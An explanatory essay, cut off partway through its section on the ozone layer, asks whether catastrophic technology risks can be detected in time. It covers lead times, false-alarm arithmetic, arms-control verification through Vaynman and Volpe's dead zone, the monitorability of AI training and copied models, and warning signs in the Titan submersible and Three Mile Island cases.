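# Whether catastrophic technology risks can be monitored before they materialise

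## What does it take to catch a technological catastrophe in advance?

A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology will cause harm on a vast scale, by accident, through deliberate misuse, or because the people running it lose control. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). There is no agreed line between a disaster and a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a catastrophe as something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give the example of a new pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people.

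Monitoring means looking for signs of a catastrophe early enough to stop it. Governments send inspectors into nuclear plants, health agencies look for unusual outbreaks, and AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release. How well this can work depends a great deal on the technology. It also depends on time and error rates, and the arithmetic for those is the same for every technology.

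### What there is to watch

Chin breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. If an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, that ability is the hazard, the release of the weapon is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. A risk materialises when people can no longer prevent large harm, only limit it. This can happen well before most of the damage occurs. For example, a contagious pathogen may become impossible to stop while few people are sick.

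A technological catastrophe may produce detectable signs while it can still be prevented. A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, emissions, purchases or hiring. A precursor is an event or condition that tends to come before the harm, such as an earthquake of a certain magnitude before a tsunami. Lead time is the time between the first detectable sign and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm.

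People who monitor technology risks can look for three things, which are often lumped together. One is a dangerous capability under construction, such as a plant that could make bomb material. This tends to give the longest lead time, but the evidence tends to be the weakest because most such capabilities are dual use, with peaceful as well as harmful applications, and may never hurt anybody.

An existing system can also drift towards failure, in which case the warning sign is a change in the odds. The European Environment Agency, in *Floods*, points out that "early warning" can mean a forecast that high water will become more frequent, so that a flood now expected once in a century would be expected once in fifty years. Such a forecast doesn't call for an evacuation, but it is probably a reason to raise the flood wall.

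The last is a harm that has begun but is still small, like the first few cases of an epidemic. The evidence is much better by then, but there may be little time left to act.

### The lead-time condition

For monitoring to be of any use in preventing a catastrophe, the following has to hold:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < lead time

The clock starts when the first sign becomes detectable, so "time to detect" is the delay before anyone notices it.

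Building security has long depended on detecting intruders early enough to stop them. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a 2007 teaching text on protecting nuclear sites, requires guards to receive an alarm, assess it, respond and interrupt the intruders before they finish their task. Schwartau, writing in *Cyber Defense Magazine*, expresses this as P > D + R: the time a barrier holds must exceed the time needed for detection plus reaction. In his example, robbers break through the ordinary glass window of a jewellery shop. The alarm goes off about a second later, but the police need another two minutes, and the robbers leave before the police arrive. A better alarm would gain the shop at most one second. Stronger glass would help much more, because it would give the police more time to arrive.

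Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same reasoning to AI and add a step for understanding the problem. Someone has to detect a problem, understand it, decide, and intervene, and late detection can defeat a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. Understanding matters as a separate step because people can notice an anomaly long before they know what it means. In the condition above, that delay counts as part of the time to decide.

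A hazard can develop too quickly for human procedures to contain it. In 2012, a software fault cost the American trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. The loss was nothing like a catastrophe in the sense used here, but *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to failures of advanced AI models, uses the case to argue for real-time monitoring and rapid intervention. It points to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges and the automatic shutdown systems in nuclear plants. People choose the triggers for these devices in advance, so almost no time is needed for a decision when a failure occurs.

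Faster detection may help very little where people still have to decide on the spot. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), even the slowest language model tested needed less than two minutes to analyse a five-minute window of a cyberattack. But ransomware can finish encrypting files in under five minutes, and human decisions and approvals usually take most of the response time.

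Reporting rules are slower still. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, while an emergency response may need the information within hours or minutes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit, the same one American biology laboratories must meet when an organism escapes containment. A day is probably fine for a near miss but would be useless for something that moves as fast as the Knight Capital fault, though the proposal does suggest emergency phone lines for urgent cases.

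Climate change is the standard example of a slow hazard, and it is not obviously easier to catch in time than a fast one. Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and that research had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before the subject reached the policy agenda. Detection therefore did not cause the delay, and Parson blames most of the later controversy on material and ideological interests opposed to controls. Even decades of notice can be too little if deciding and acting also take decades. This is presumably why the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in *Early warning system*, counts communication and preparedness as parts of a warning system, along with monitoring and forecasting.

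### Why most alarms may be false

So far the alarm has been reliable. Real ones make two kinds of error, and when the danger is rare the consequences are surprising.

Suppose that 10,000 projects are under way in some field and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor checks them all. Its detection probability, the chance that a real danger sets off an alarm, is 95%. Its false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless project sets one off, is 5%. These are good figures, and nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. The expected results are:

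| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of 509 alarms, 9.5 (1.9%) are real. The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless project in twenty, but there are 999 harmless projects for every dangerous one, so false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Adjusting a warning system's sensitivity only trades missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, under assumptions favourable to the polygraph. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for flagging someone would cut the false alarms to 39 but miss 8 of the 10 spies.

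The alarms are still useful. In the example, an alarm raises the chance that a given project is dangerous from 0.1% to 1.9%, nearly nineteenfold, which justifies a closer look but falls far short of justifying an accusation. The National Research Council similarly advised treating a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation. A second check with the same error rates, run on the 509 flagged projects, would leave about 9 dangerous ones and 25 harmless ones, so roughly a quarter of the projects still flagged would be dangerous. This works only if the second check makes its mistakes independently. If both checks react to the same innocent feature, the second adds nothing. For the polygraph, the council found that no more accurate follow-up test existed.

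Narrowing the list of projects beforehand helps even more. If the watchers could somehow cut it from 10,000 to 200 and still include all the dangerous ones, the original monitor would raise about 19 alarms, half of them real.

Follow-up also uses up lead time. If one team needs a week per alarm, 509 alarms will keep it busy for almost ten years, so whoever receives an alarm may have to act before knowing whether it is real. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, recommend choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, which means weighting the loss from each possible mistake by its probability. With 1.9% of alarms real, a step that would reliably prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm is more than about 53 times as bad as taking that step against a harmless project. A request for documents or a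 short pause could easily meet that threshold, but an air strike would be much harder to justify.

When the harm is catastrophic, a large enough estimate of the loss makes almost any response to almost any alarm look justified, so the rule is only as reliable as that estimate. Economou and colleagues call estimating the losses the hardest and most important part of the exercise. Graded responses avoid some of the difficulty. Britain's weather service, for example, tells people to be aware at a yellow warning, be prepared at amber and take action at red. Forecasters also worry that false alarms will erode trust, though there is some argument that people keep their trust in a system if they understand why a false alarm happened.

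A monitor with a separate 95% chance of catching each of the ten projects would miss only half a project on average, but it would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one. That is a serious risk where a single project could cause a catastrophe. The 95% rate also may not hold against people who are trying to hide. The National Research Council worried that trained subjects could beat the polygraph, and that the spies who mattered most would have the strongest reasons to learn how.

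### Collingridge's dilemma

Monitoring of this kind depends on knowing what harm to look for, and with a new technology the watchers may not know. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, centred his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) on this problem. He argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but know too little about its effects at that stage to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

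*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing the design or use of cars would have been simple, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but cars are hard to change because so many other technologies have developed around them and would have to change too.

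The lead-time condition becomes harder to meet as people come to depend on the technology, because acting then takes longer. By the time the first sign of harm appears, the time needed to act may already exceed the lead time.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for without some ability to predict what will go wrong. Catastrophic risks pose a further difficulty, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it.

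A more promising reply is that people know more at the start than the dilemma implies. Parson argues that new technologies often carry familiar risks. Much of the harm comes from flows of material and energy, such as fuel burned, pollutants emitted and waste left behind, which engineers can measure and predict even when the technology is unfamiliar. By his account, most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the preceding forty years involved risks of this kind. Croy similarly argues that predictability is a matter of degree, and that forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908.

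This seems right, and it rules out the fatalistic reading of Collingridge. But Parson's successes mostly came late. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, and he concedes that this counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. A catastrophic risk is more or less by definition one where the damage is too sudden or irreversible for a late fix. He also says that early knowledge is much poorer for some kinds of risk. Sometimes scientists have yet to discover how a technology causes harm. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when chemists found in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. And the danger from synthetic biology and AI, which he classes as diffuse and weakly defined technologies, depends heavily on what people choose to do with them, and measuring material flows gives little indication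 of that.

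## What makes a dangerous project easy or hard to see?

Some dangers come from projects in which people set out to build something harmful and may be hiding it. Most research on monitoring such projects concerns arms control, meaning agreements between states to limit their weapons. States that sign these agreements want to know whether the others are cheating, so the history of the negotiations is a fair guide to what outsiders could see, what more they wanted to see, and what the other side refused to show them.

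### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual use explains little about whether anyone can monitor it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two more specific properties matter: distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the harmful use of a technology from the peaceful one. It rests on four attributes:

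- Physical properties. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship needs. A pathogen is microscopic, and the same one may sit in a vaccine laboratory and in a weapons programme.
- Development pathway, meaning the steps and equipment that go into making the thing. A country can build the plants that produce bomb material as part of a nuclear power programme, and the two paths need not separate until it starts work on the weapon itself.
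- Deployment pattern. Space rockets usually spend days on open launch pads at well-known sites, while long-range missiles sit in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, ready to fire at short notice.
- Speed of conversion, or how quickly the owner could turn the peaceful version into a weapon. Slow conversion gives observers more time to notice, so it adds to lead time.

Weapons work that looks like civilian work is hard to detect even when inspectors can go almost anywhere. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forced Germany to admit Allied inspectors, who had to tell weapons machinery from ordinary machinery in a country with about 7,000 factories. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the firm Rheinmetall still produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

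Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection of it reveals. Integration depends on pervasiveness, the range of jobs the technology does, and on marginal cost, the cost of making and fielding one more unit. Cheap technologies tend to spread. Suppose two countries agree to ban armed drones. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for them will also learn how the host builds its other drones, how many it could make in a war, and perhaps some trade secrets. A nuclear plant is separate from most of a country's other activities, so an inspector there would learn a lot about nuclear technology but little else.

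In short, distinguishability determines how closely outsiders need to look, and integration determines how much the host loses by letting them.

### The four combinations

Long-range missiles have been both distinguishable and niche since about 1970, but before then they were harder to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers. Because the Soviet Union was launching satellites and warheads on the same rockets from the same sites, the proposal called for inspectors at space-rocket factories as well as missile plants, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles had moved into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on their launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

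Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few other uses. Telling them apart takes intrusive inspections, which states have mostly been willing to accept because inspectors learn little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspectors can still miss a weapons programme, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden one in the early 1990s showed.

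Warships are the reverse, easy to distinguish but highly integrated. An inspector in a naval shipyard could learn a great deal, but battleships are visible from outside. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections.

The last combination, hard to distinguish and highly integrated, is what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Outsiders need to look closely, and the host can't risk letting them. Satellites came to fit this description in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by then armies and businesses were relying on satellites for many different jobs. The superpowers negotiated over a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and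 that inspections might disclose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe looked for such patterns in 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for them. Five of these changed character over time, so they split each into two periods, which gives 29 cases:

| | Niche | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Limits of some kind in 2 of 2 cases (example: long-range missiles after 1970) | Limits in 16 of 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries (example: warships) |
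| Hard to distinguish | Limits in 3 of 6 (example: nuclear technology) | Limits in 1 of 5 (example: satellites after 1970) |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly violated. The other failures there involve cyber weapons, motor vehicles, and drones since 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence and civilian models began to multiply.

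How easy a technology is to monitor can evidently change, so monitoring that works today may stop working. It may again be getting harder to tell missiles from space rockets. Iran has launched a satellite from a mobile launcher and has tested solid-fuelled space rockets, and mobile launchers and solid fuel both used to be signs of a weapon.

### How far to trust the pattern

Vaynman and Volpe scored each case by writing a short history of the technology, judging each attribute, deciding which attributes mattered most, and settling on "high" or "low". They had a written codebook but no formula for weighting the attributes. They left out components and production tools, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, because states had never had much reason to limit them. This choice counted against their own theory, since nearly all of these technologies would have fallen in the dead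 zone.

Still, the evidence doesn't separate the cases as neatly as the table does. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical scores: hard to distinguish, niche in the armed forces, and widespread in the economy. Yet the table groups chemical technology with nuclear technology and puts biotechnology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe separated them by asking whether military or commercial worries had weighed more in the negotiations. The chemical industry was already heavily regulated and had few secrets left to lose, so governments persuaded it to accept inspectors, while biotechnology companies successfully resisted inspections. This account is plausible, but it uses the negotiations to classify the cases and then uses the classification to explain the outcome of the negotiations.

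The theory's predictions for niche technologies that are hard to distinguish are also loose. It expects "modest" prospects there, with intrusive inspections likely. This is hard to refute, because both the failure of the 1964 freeze and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons and had no inspections, count as strong support.

More important for monitoring, the study measures whether states reached agreements, not whether anyone could detect the danger. Parties to the biological convention had an agreement but missed the violation. States may also fail to agree for reasons unrelated to technology, such as an unequal balance of power, which the study doesn't measure. The contrast between 1 of 5 and 16 of 16 is therefore suggestive, but the figures should not be read as probabilities. The best evidence is the archival record of negotiators complaining about these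 same two problems at the time.

### Showing enough, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspectors. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Without that danger, a state could dispel others' fear of cheating by admitting inspectors, so this fear alone can't explain why states rarely limit their weapons.

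They set this out in a mathematical model. One state may secretly try to arm, and the other wants to stop it. In each period, an attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with detection probability *τ*. A success becomes obvious at once. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep its promise if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

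Here *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which it withdraws if it discovers cheating, and *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were punished. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success and costs 5, the weapons are worth 100, and the reward is worth 30. The expected profit is 15, so the chance of discovery must be at least 50%, which requires a detection probability of 37.5%. If the weapons were worth 130, the required detection probability would rise to 62.5%, because the attempt would be more profitable.

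This gives a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspections may reveal the host's weaknesses. Beyond some point, the other state would rather exploit that knowledge by attacking or racing ahead than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

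The model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, since a state might be punished even if it kept its word. Something like this happened in Iraq.

#### Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but Saddam's palaces, where he lived, were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see inside them. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

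Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the lack of reassurance contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the war would not have happened. This seems too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which is a good reason not to want permanent inspectors. The case still shows that refusing an inspection is weak evidence of guilt when the inspectors may be working for people who want to kill the host country's leaders.

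#### The interwar years

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft production was harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. A limit on air forces would therefore have needed inspectors.

Britain opposed them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it was relying on other countries not knowing. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn the state of American defences in the Philippines.

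Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections would otherwise have been good enough, since Britain and France both thought the Versailles inspections in Germany had worked. The two countries seem to have been somewhat too confident, because Rheinmetall developed artillery in secret.

#### The Cold War

In the early 1980s, the superpowers were discussing a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small enough to move on trucks and hide from satellites. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept it either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

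In the second round of talks, the United States proposed much narrower inspections, limited to a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both countries accepted this, even though inspectors might miss some violations, and they signed the treaty in 1987. The inspections also had an end date, which limited how much either side could learn.

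The two studies disagree about what made the SALT agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without permission. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, and that the talks succeeded only once missiles and space rockets had come to look different. Both changes were probably necessary, because a distinctive missile silo helps with monitoring only if the other side can see it. But we can't separate the two causes by comparing one failed negotiation with one successful one. By the time the talks succeeded, the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missile numbers, which made a limit more attractive to it.

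Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure is not an estimate of how much spending the trade-off caused. They also chose the settings for variety rather than at random. Still, the trade-off appears in three very different settings, and in the negotiators' own words, so it is hard to dismiss as a special feature of one conflict. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument and the dead zone to AI, and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

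### Why better sensors can make agreement harder

One possible remedy is a neutral inspectorate that looks at everything and reports only whether the host is complying. But the host has to trust it, and American spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Another remedy would be better technology. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that it can help or hurt, depending on three things.

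Sensors that work from outside the country usually help. Satellites can photograph a missile base with or without a treaty, so an agreement that relies on them exposes nothing new. Small commercial satellites are even better, because a government can publish their pictures as proof of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

Sensors that need the host's permission are more difficult. The host wants what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the two sides can limit what a device collects and the inspecting side can prove that it has respected the limit. A fixed camera does fairly well, since both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp the picture is. A human inspector does worse, because inspectors remember what they saw even if guards confiscate their notes. A drone may do worse still, because it can change course in flight, and its owner might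 have to reveal secret details of how it works to prove that it won't. An old, well-understood instrument can therefore be more acceptable to the host than a better new one.

AI makes it even harder for the host of an inspection to know which details to hide, because analysts could use AI to combine a harmless-looking detail with thousands of others.

Finally, technology can help people conceal things. Concealment makes agreement harder to reach when it hides violations and easier when it protects unrelated secrets, and most methods will do both. Even a good sensor becomes less useful once the people it monitors understand how it works. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained details of their reconnaissance satellites and would learn how to hide missiles from them.

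Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. Drones should make agreements more likely if they can monitor from outside, but less likely if they need permission to enter. The effect of 3D printing is mixed. Apart from satellites, these tools were not yet an explicit part of arms control monitoring, so their effects are forecasts. These expectations also concern only whether states will agree to monitoring, and a government that spies without permission can still benefit from every improvement in the tools.

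### What the arms control research leaves out

This research is mostly about cases in which a few governments know about each other and each builds its own arsenal. Many dangerous projects aren't like this, and at least four other properties affect whether anyone can detect them.

A dangerous project is easier to see when few people are able to do the work. If only ten governments could carry it out, intelligence agencies could watch each one. If 50,000 people could, even an accurate monitor would raise more false alarms than anyone could investigate, as in the earlier example of 10,000 projects.

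An expensive project is easier to notice than a cheap one because spending leaves traces such as construction, contracts and hiring. Cost also limits who can try. In 2022 dollars, an American Titan II missile cost $20.7 million and each hardened site another $78 million. Vaynman and Volpe consider cost only as a reason why a technology spreads and becomes integrated.

A dangerous project is easier to see when it needs scarce inputs that monitors can count. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can follow the material instead of searching every building for a bomb. Biological weapons have no equivalent scarce input, since laboratories all over the world own equipment that could serve a weapons programme. Inputs can also become less scarce. In the 1970s, gas centrifuges made enriching uranium cheaper and easier than it had been in enormous gaseous diffusion plants.

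The last property is whether people can copy the result. A country that wants a hundred missiles has to build each one, which gives observers another chance to detect the project. A computer program has to be written only once, and then anyone who has it can copy it without a factory, a large budget or any of the other signatures of the original work. For something dangerous enough, the lead time may end when the first copy leaves its developer's control, well before anyone uses it.

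This is why AI appears twice in the table below. Training one of the largest models takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, while copying the finished model takes a storage device and an internet connection. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has already been through training, the stage that is easiest to see.

For missiles, nuclear material, pathogens and cyber weapons, the ratings for distinguishability and integration come from Vaynman and Volpe. All other ratings are rough judgements. Monitoring is easiest where distinguishability is high, integration is low, few people can do the work, the cost is high, the inputs are scarce and nobody can copy the result.

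| | Distinguishability | Integration | People able to do it | Cost | Scarce inputs | Can people copy the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | High: silos and most mobile launchers have no role in space launch | Low: they carry warheads or satellites and do little else | Few: the work takes large engineering teams, usually a state's | High: missiles and hardened sites both cost millions | Yes: large rocket motors and precise guidance | No: each missile needs building |
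| Nuclear material | Low: the same plants can serve power stations and bombs | Low: it has few uses, mostly at separate sites | Few: production takes an industrial programme | High: enrichment and reprocessing plants are major investments | Yes: uranium and specialised plants | No: each kilogram needs producing |
| Pathogens | Low: medicine uses the same organisms, equipment and methods | Low in the armed forces, high in the economy: biotechnology is now a large industry | Medium: many people can grow microbes, but fewer can make a working weapon | Medium: a first programme is expensive, later production can be cheap | Mostly no: suitable equipment is widespread | Yes: pathogens reproduce |
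| Cyber weapons | Low: attackers and defenders use the same tools | High: armies, spies and businesses all use them | Many: though the most advanced attacks take rare skill | Low to medium: modest budgets can do damage | No: ordinary computers are enough | Yes: others can modify and reuse exposed code |
| AI training | Low: a large run may be visible, but its purpose is not | High: one model can do many civilian and military jobs | Few for the largest models, many for small ones | High for the largest models: chips, power and staff are expensive | Yes for the largest models: advanced chips | Yes: the finished model is a set of files |
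| Copied AI models | Low: the same files serve harmless and harmful users | High: users can put one model to work almost anywhere | Many: downloading and running a model takes ordinary computing skills | Low to copy, higher to run at scale | None for copying, though large models need powerful chips to run | Yes: every copy is exact and can produce more |

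## Do accidents and slowly building harms give warning?

Nobody sets out to cause an industrial accident or a hole in the ozone layer, so people should have less reason to hide the early signs than they would in a secret weapons programme. The signs often exist, sometimes for years. When they don't prevent harm, it is usually because people don't notice them or don't know what they mean.

### How disasters incubate

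The British sociologist Barry Turner read the official inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain over an eleven-year period and found that most of the disasters had been developing for a long time. *Barry Turner*, a study of his place in safety science, sets out the stages he described. At first, people share certain beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate unnoticed during an "incubation period". Eventually something triggers the disaster, and a public inquiry helps people revise their beliefs.

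One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The same heap had slipped in 1963, and a local engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But the coal industry thought of danger as underground and had no real policy for keeping waste heaps stable.

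Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, distinguishes three ways organisations fail to act on such warnings. The signs may not fit what people believe, so nobody recognises them. People may see a warning and explain it away. Or they may take it seriously, but the organisation's structure keeps them from responding adequately.

Turner worked backwards from disasters, so his work is good evidence that they tend to have precursors. Its use for monitoring is limited because it doesn't show how often the same precursors lead to nothing. An inquiry with a year to search would probably find ignored warnings in almost any large organisation, including those where nothing went wrong.

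### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate, an American company, had installed a warning system on its submersible, the *Titan*, and the system recorded the warning. The company took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, in a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. Eight acoustic sensors picked up the sound of damage to the hull, and strain gauges measured how it deformed under pressure. A screen showed the pilot green, yellow or red. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, said the system would give ample warning of a failure.

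The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes a loud bang at the end of the *Titan*'s Dive 80, on 15 July 2022. People inside the vessel and in a small boat nearby heard it as the *Titan* neared the surface. In the same fraction of a second, five acoustic sensors registered very high readings and the strain readings jumped. The other three acoustic sensors registered almost nothing, and had probably not worked all season. The investigators concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had separated, greatly weakening the hull.

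On the next three dives, the hull responded differently to pressure. In roughly the top 500 metres, strain no longer changed in a straight line with depth. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which hid the change. Investigators could see it immediately when they plotted the same numbers against depth.

OceanGate's director of engineering noticed that a few gauges had shifted and told Rush. Rush decided that the submersible had probably moved in its frame and that nobody needed to investigate further. Staff had looked over the outside of the vessel, but a coating covered the hull, and damage between the hull's layers would have been invisible anyway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that the company should have taken the *Titan* out of service immediately after Dive 80. On 18 June 2023, during Dive 88, the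 submersible imploded and killed all five people on board, including Rush.

The lead time was about eleven months, and OceanGate only had to stop diving to prevent the harm. Few people monitoring dangerous technology can expect conditions this good.

The monitoring system also had serious flaws. Rush set the thresholds for the colours himself, and no employee could explain them. The company never tested a full-size hull to destruction, so it had little idea what readings would precede a failure. The system reset its data after each dive, which discarded the record of accumulating damage. A Boeing engineer testified that the hull could buckle without triggering an alert.

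*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, blames the *Titan* submersible disaster on the lack of a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, and argues that AI developers are in the same position. This explanation of the disaster is only partly right. With a mature theory, OceanGate could have worked out how many more dives the hull would survive. But nobody needed one to see that the hull had changed after a loud bang, or to conclude that it needed a proper inspection. The company had fired senior staff, and the threat of dismissal discouraged others from raising safety concerns. This probably mattered at least as much as the missing theory.

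### Accidents that nobody foresees

Turner's account suggests that a more attentive organisation could have caught the signs. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems even an attentive organisation would miss them. Cooke, in an introduction to the study of disaster risk, explains the two properties Perrow blamed. A system has high interactive complexity if one part can affect many others in ways the system's operators can't see or understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly causes changes in another, with little slack between them. A system with both properties will sooner or later have a major accident, because small faults combine in ways nobody anticipated and spread before anyone can work out what is happening.

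Accidents are hard to foresee partly because engineers cannot study every combination of components that could fail together. A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible groups of three.

Perrow's leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. The operators also concluded from other instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

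Tight coupling shortens the lead time, and complexity lengthens the time people need to understand what they are seeing. Perrow recommended simpler systems that operators can understand, with buffers to slow the spread of a fault. But he thought that complex systems need operators who can act on their own judgement, while tightly coupled ones need central control, and it is hard to provide both. Extra safety devices may make things worse, because they add complexity and can encourage managers to take more risks. He recommended giving up technologies that are both very complex and very tightly coupled.

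The main reply to Perrow comes from research on high-reliability organisations. Air traffic control, nuclear power plants and naval aircraft carriers all look dangerous by his criteria, but many have run for years with few serious accidents. Their staff look for small errors and treat them as possible signs of a larger problem. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. On an American carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting something wrong on the deck.

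Critics also call Perrow's theory vague and hard to test, and this seems fair, because after almost any accident someone can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled. On the other hand, high-reliability organisations have had a lot of practice. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times and learn from many small mistakes, but the first people to run a new and dangerous technology have no such experience.

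The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. Suppose that good management cuts the chance of a major accident to 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, which would be an excellent record. With 400 plants, there would still be a major accident about every 25 years on average. A society might accept that rate if each accident ruined one plant, but not if each killed millions of people.

### The ozone layer

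Harms that build slowly leave more time to act. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but scientists then revised their forecasts downwards. By 1984, the National Research Council expected an eventual ozone loss of only 2 to 4%.

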